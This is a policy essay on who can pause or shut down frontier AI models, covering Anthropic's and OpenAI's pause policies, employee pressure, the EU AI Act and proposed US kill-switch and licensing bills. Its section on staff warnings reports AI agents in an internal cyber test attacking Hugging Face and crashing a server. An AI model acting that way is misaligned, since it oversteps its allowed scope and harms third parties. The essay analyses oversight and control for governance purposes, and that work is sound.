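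Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead. According to the magazine, the company would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular Risk Reports, which GovAI says must assess both the overall danger and the marginal risk of Anthropic's own models. The company can use such a report to say that the industry as a whole is taking too much risk, even if it decides to continue its own development.

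OpenAI has had a comparable clause since April 2025. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without similar ones, but it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

There is a sensible argument for both clauses, since a company that stops alone may just lose its customers to a less careful competitor. But judging a model by its marginal risk has the same weakness here as in OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. If five companies have equally dangerous models, each of the last four to launch can truthfully argue that its model adds little risk. Requiring the trust's approval at least means that someone without a direct shareholding has to accept this argument.

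Anthropic's old promise was clearer, but the company might not have kept it the first time doing so was expensive. In the new policy, Anthropic is more candid about what it would do. The policy is also easier to change, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

Even after weakening the promise, Anthropic paused some training that summer and again in November. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that on 14 August Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The summer pause, which it disclosed about two weeks later, may well have been under way when it said this.

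### When staff saw a warning and carried on

The people who can stop a test may also misread warning signs. Staff noticed suspicious activity before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and on 27 June they traced it to a cybersecurity test. According to Not For Private Gain's account of OpenAI's technical report, the staff who responded advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

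These employees apparently had both evidence of a problem and the power to stop the model. The danger is much easier to see now than it was in June, when an odd message between agents might have looked like an ordinary bug. Nobody has said publicly whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier trouble. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack.

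OpenAI eventually shut down one of the models involved, an unreleased research prototype. The company said it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not say who made that decision. Under its August rules, staff are expected to pause an agent if they cannot quickly rule out a serious breach. Those rules would have made it harder to let the June test continue.

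### How much influence do employees have?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,100 signatures when first reported and more than 1,200 by the next day. Amodei signed it, as did Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The letter is weaker evidence of pressure on employers than the number of signatures suggests, because employees were mostly asking for something their bosses also wanted. It asked for the US government's help, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also reported Altman saying that OpenAI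 had helped shape the wording.

The letter also didn't cause OpenAI's first halt that summer, since the company says it stopped its models' riskiest research work immediately after the attack. The letter could have made later pauses easier to defend, but no company has said that it did.

Resignations put more direct pressure on a company, because experienced safety researchers are hard to replace. By mid-August OpenAI had lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; and two other senior people who had worked on safety or the company's mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. That is plausible, but it is an outsider's guess. Heidecke had announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot have been his reason for leaving.

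More resignations followed in the autumn. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

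In November, Axios reported that employees thought some unreleased models were unsafe to ship. Anthropic paused its general releases at the end of that month, but Amodei said this was because its misuse filters needed to improve. Staff may have persuaded him, but the timing does not show that they did.

Employees' influence is much better documented when they produce test results. OpenAI's researchers warned about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company cited the faults they had found as its reason for cancelling the model.

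The most powerful staff protest on record supported a chief executive against his board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep the company together without him. A committee that wanted to cancel an important model would also need at least some of the staff to accept its decision.

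### Rivals, customers and investors

Competition has affected the companies' rules. Kaplan gave it as a reason for changing Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI wrote it into its framework. Its effect on any particular launch is harder to establish. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits that all developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, so fear of rivals does not always prevent a pause.

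Customers have influenced at least one launch. Users in a trial liked the flattering GPT-4o update before it launched. Customers usually have more influence over whether a company withdraws a product than over whether it cancels one they have never seen.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to go public, which gives them a reason to avoid missed launches and scandals. Axios repeats a report by The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Amodei does not seem to have taken the advice, since he announced the training delay about five weeks after the company filed for its share offering.

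## Which laws and proposals would let outsiders stop a model?

The company that built a model has usually decided whether to stop it. The European Union now has the clearest legal power to overrule that company. The United States has no federal law written for stopping a model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed several more.

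### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make providers restrict, withdraw or recall a *general-purpose model*, one that can do many different tasks. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission "requests" this, but a provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The same article lets the Commission ask for milder measures. It can tell a provider to comply with the Act's other duties, or to reduce a risk, but the latter only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm in the EU. The article's only condition for a withdrawal is that it be "necessary and appropriate". That is surprisingly vague for the strongest of the three powers, and a provider would probably challenge a withdrawal in court.

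A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a problem. The Commission can then demand access to the model and appoint outside experts to test it. Its AI Office can open talks with the provider before requesting anything, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. The Act doesn't require these talks, but a company that had them would know what the problem was before it lost its product. Anthropic says it did not know this before it lost its product in June.

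National authorities supervise most finished AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If an authority finds that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act's rules, it can give the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system from the national market. It can also act against a dangerous system that follows every rule. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority.

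These national powers also apply from August 2026, but the authorities may have less to enforce at first. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the detailed duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

The Act exempts most of what happens before a model or system reaches the market, including research, testing and development. The Commission therefore probably could not have stopped the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had run them in Paris.

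### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

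None of this lets California or New York order a developer to stop a model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's governor negotiated that ban out of the final law.

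SB 53 gives a company's own promises some legal force. If a developer's published framework says it will pause at a certain threshold and the developer doesn't pause, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

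SB 53 is more useful as a source of information than as a way to stop a model. Developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which outsiders would otherwise rarely see. But officials have no power to halt the work if a summary alarms them.

### Four federal proposals

Congress had not passed any of the proposals in the table by 4 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

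| Proposal | Stage | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Use after deployment, in an emergency | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Release | The federal government | New version out; the July version went to committee |
| MONITOR Act | Release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December 2026 |
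| SAFE AI Act | Development, internal use and release | Commerce Secretary, with CAISI setting limits | Discussion draft |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy, a Republican, was about to introduce his own kill switch bill, that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and that Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None of these proposals had a vote scheduled.

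### A switch that has to work

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to use that ability. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the response would be graduated, from slowing a model down to switching it off. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records.

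The bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that a developer without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day. Defying an order for six weeks could cost up to $840 million. A leading company might be able to afford that, but it would be far harder to ignore than a fine under SB 53.

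Requiring companies to keep a working shut-off switch may prove more useful than having the power to order them to use it. OpenAI's automatic shut-off failed in September 2026. A company that could be fined for a broken switch has a good reason to test it before an emergency.

It is less clear when the government could use the switch. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. An agent that breaks into another company's network clearly fits. A model that a user tricks into writing an attack arguably does too, since its developer didn't intend that either. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the department that would issue the orders, would decide which models and incidents count.

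The bill's sponsors say it addresses the Hugging Face attack and the shutdown of Fable, but they describe it as covering deployed models that go rogue. OpenAI's agents were still in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. If the final rules cover only deployed models, the government would still have no way to stop the kind of incident that prompted the bill.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. House Democrats have since chosen him to chair their caucus.

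### Permission to release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not the government, would verify the models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime and says it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The obvious precedent is OpenAI's wait for GPT-5.6, although the White House denied that OpenAI needed its permission.

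The FRONTIER Act, which began as the core of a larger draft, has changed a lot in a few months. Under that draft, as described in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, private verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to the government at least twice a year. If a verifier thought a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. A judge would therefore have heard both sides, which did not happen with Fable.

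LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the version that reached the House on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the bill's main parts as transparency rules, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency power, and limits on state law in three areas.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her, has not formally joined the new one. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three recent proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would still let the government block dangerous models, and developers can't easily prepare for a test without knowing what they need to do to pass.

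### Evaluators inside, and limits on growth

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The bill is the only one of these proposals that clearly covers AI companies' internal use of their models. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before staff used them and before the public did. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block their release.

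Hashim and colleagues think the most important part is the power to slow development itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing group, could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or what goes into building them. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability. An evaluator can count chips and read electricity bills, but developers and regulators could argue for months about whether a model has become 20% or 40% more capable. However, better training methods improve a model without extra chips, so a limit on computing alone would gradually become less effective.

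The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, so a developer would owe compensation to a victim like Hugging Face even if no official had ordered a stop. The bill would also include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

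Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not be in place until July 2028. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra within 11 weeks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes. He wants qualified third parties to test them and the government to be able to block or reverse a release if a model fails. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could use this power only for those four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

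Amodei goes further in his November essay, proposing legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of all frontier AI development. The speed limit would be a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Of the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to his proposal.

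Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can add to, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes these passages with approval. Amodei's position may reflect a real change of mind, but the bill Anthropic backs when one gets close to a vote will be better evidence.

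OpenAI says democratic governments should set the rules on the pace of AI development, but it has been less willing to let them block a launch. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes the company's plan for federal oversight, noting that CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Altman and Brockman's November call for shared limits suggests that OpenAI may now accept more constraints, but someone would still need the power to enforce them.

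### Could officials abuse the power?

A president who dislikes a company could use a shutdown power to punish it. The June order against Anthropic, issued while the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon, makes this a serious worry. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that the kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when they would be justified.

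Officials can already stop a model under export-control law, which has hardly any safeguards for the company. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office makes this argument for legislation, and says that clear standards would let companies and their customers understand the rules while allowing the government to act quickly against genuine risks. A good statute would list the permitted grounds, require written reasons and give the company a prompt hearing, as California did when it suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits. But unless Congress also restricts the use of export controls, an official who can't meet the new law's conditions can use the old one instead.

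### Do regulators know enough?

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks these were good reasons to ask only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, but he thinks the risks are now specific enough to test for.

The *Washington Examiner* piece favors private verifiers on the grounds that reliable safety tests don't exist yet, so somebody has to develop them quickly and keep rebuilding them as models change. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors.

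Staffing matters as much as knowledge. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, and one team needs four weeks to test a model. That makes 30 models a year, and one team can test 13, so the government needs three teams. With only one team, the other 17 models would be released untested under a rule like the one in OpenAI's plan. If developers instead had to wait for approval however long it took, those 17 would be delayed, including any that were safe. Either rule would work only if legislators paid for enough staff.

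### Would large companies capture the regulator?

Companies that help write the rules may write rules that suit them, and Anthropic's leaked draft shows why people worry about this. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and for compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

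A developer that pays for its own audit can pick the most lenient auditor. Anthropic has proposed a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The evaluators would have no financial ties to the companies. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts need a similar safeguard because both rely on outside verifiers. Government evaluators don't depend on fees from the companies, but some will hope for a better-paid job at the company they inspect.

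Some people also fear that heavy rules would protect big companies from small competitors. The Kill Switch Act's thresholds for revenue and computing would exempt most small companies, but they would also exempt a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers.

### Would the United States fall behind China?

American law can't make a developer in China stop, which is partly why Amodei rejects a general pause. But he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down in other ways, including tighter controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this.

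The objection is weaker against blocking a release than against limiting the growth of capabilities. If the government blocks a release, the developer loses sales but can continue its research, so it should lose little of its technical lead. A limit on the growth of capabilities is meant to slow the research itself. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would therefore have to consider how far ahead American companies were, which is as much a question of foreign intelligence as of AI safety. If it set strict limits and overestimated the lead, Chinese developers could overtake American ones before it noticed.

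### Is it legal for companies to pause together?

A company can pause alone without breaking competition law. Agreeing with rivals to pause is riskier, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised each other not to release anything for six weeks, their customers would get new products later and none of the three would risk losing business to the others.

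Good intentions might not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agreed to halt releases together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI developers could argue that they were agreeing on safety measures, not prices, and a court might accept a narrow agreement, such as one to share warnings about attacks. But a joint halt to releases looks much more like the kind of agreement the law is meant to prevent.

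Legislation would largely solve this problem. If a statute requires every developer to wait 60 days, nobody has to agree on anything with a competitor. Companies can generally lobby for such a law together without breaking antitrust rules. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Using it might be quicker than passing a new law, but it would again leave the decision to the president.

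### Open weights

Neither an American shutdown order nor a European recall would reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A law that applies only in an emergency is therefore nearly useless against open-weight models.

Approval before release would work better, but a regulator would have to be stricter with open weights than with a hosted model, and ask what the model could do after retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If a foreign developer has already published a model, governments can still forbid domestic companies to host it or build it into products. Such a ban would keep most businesses from using the model, but not a criminal with a copy and enough chips to run it.
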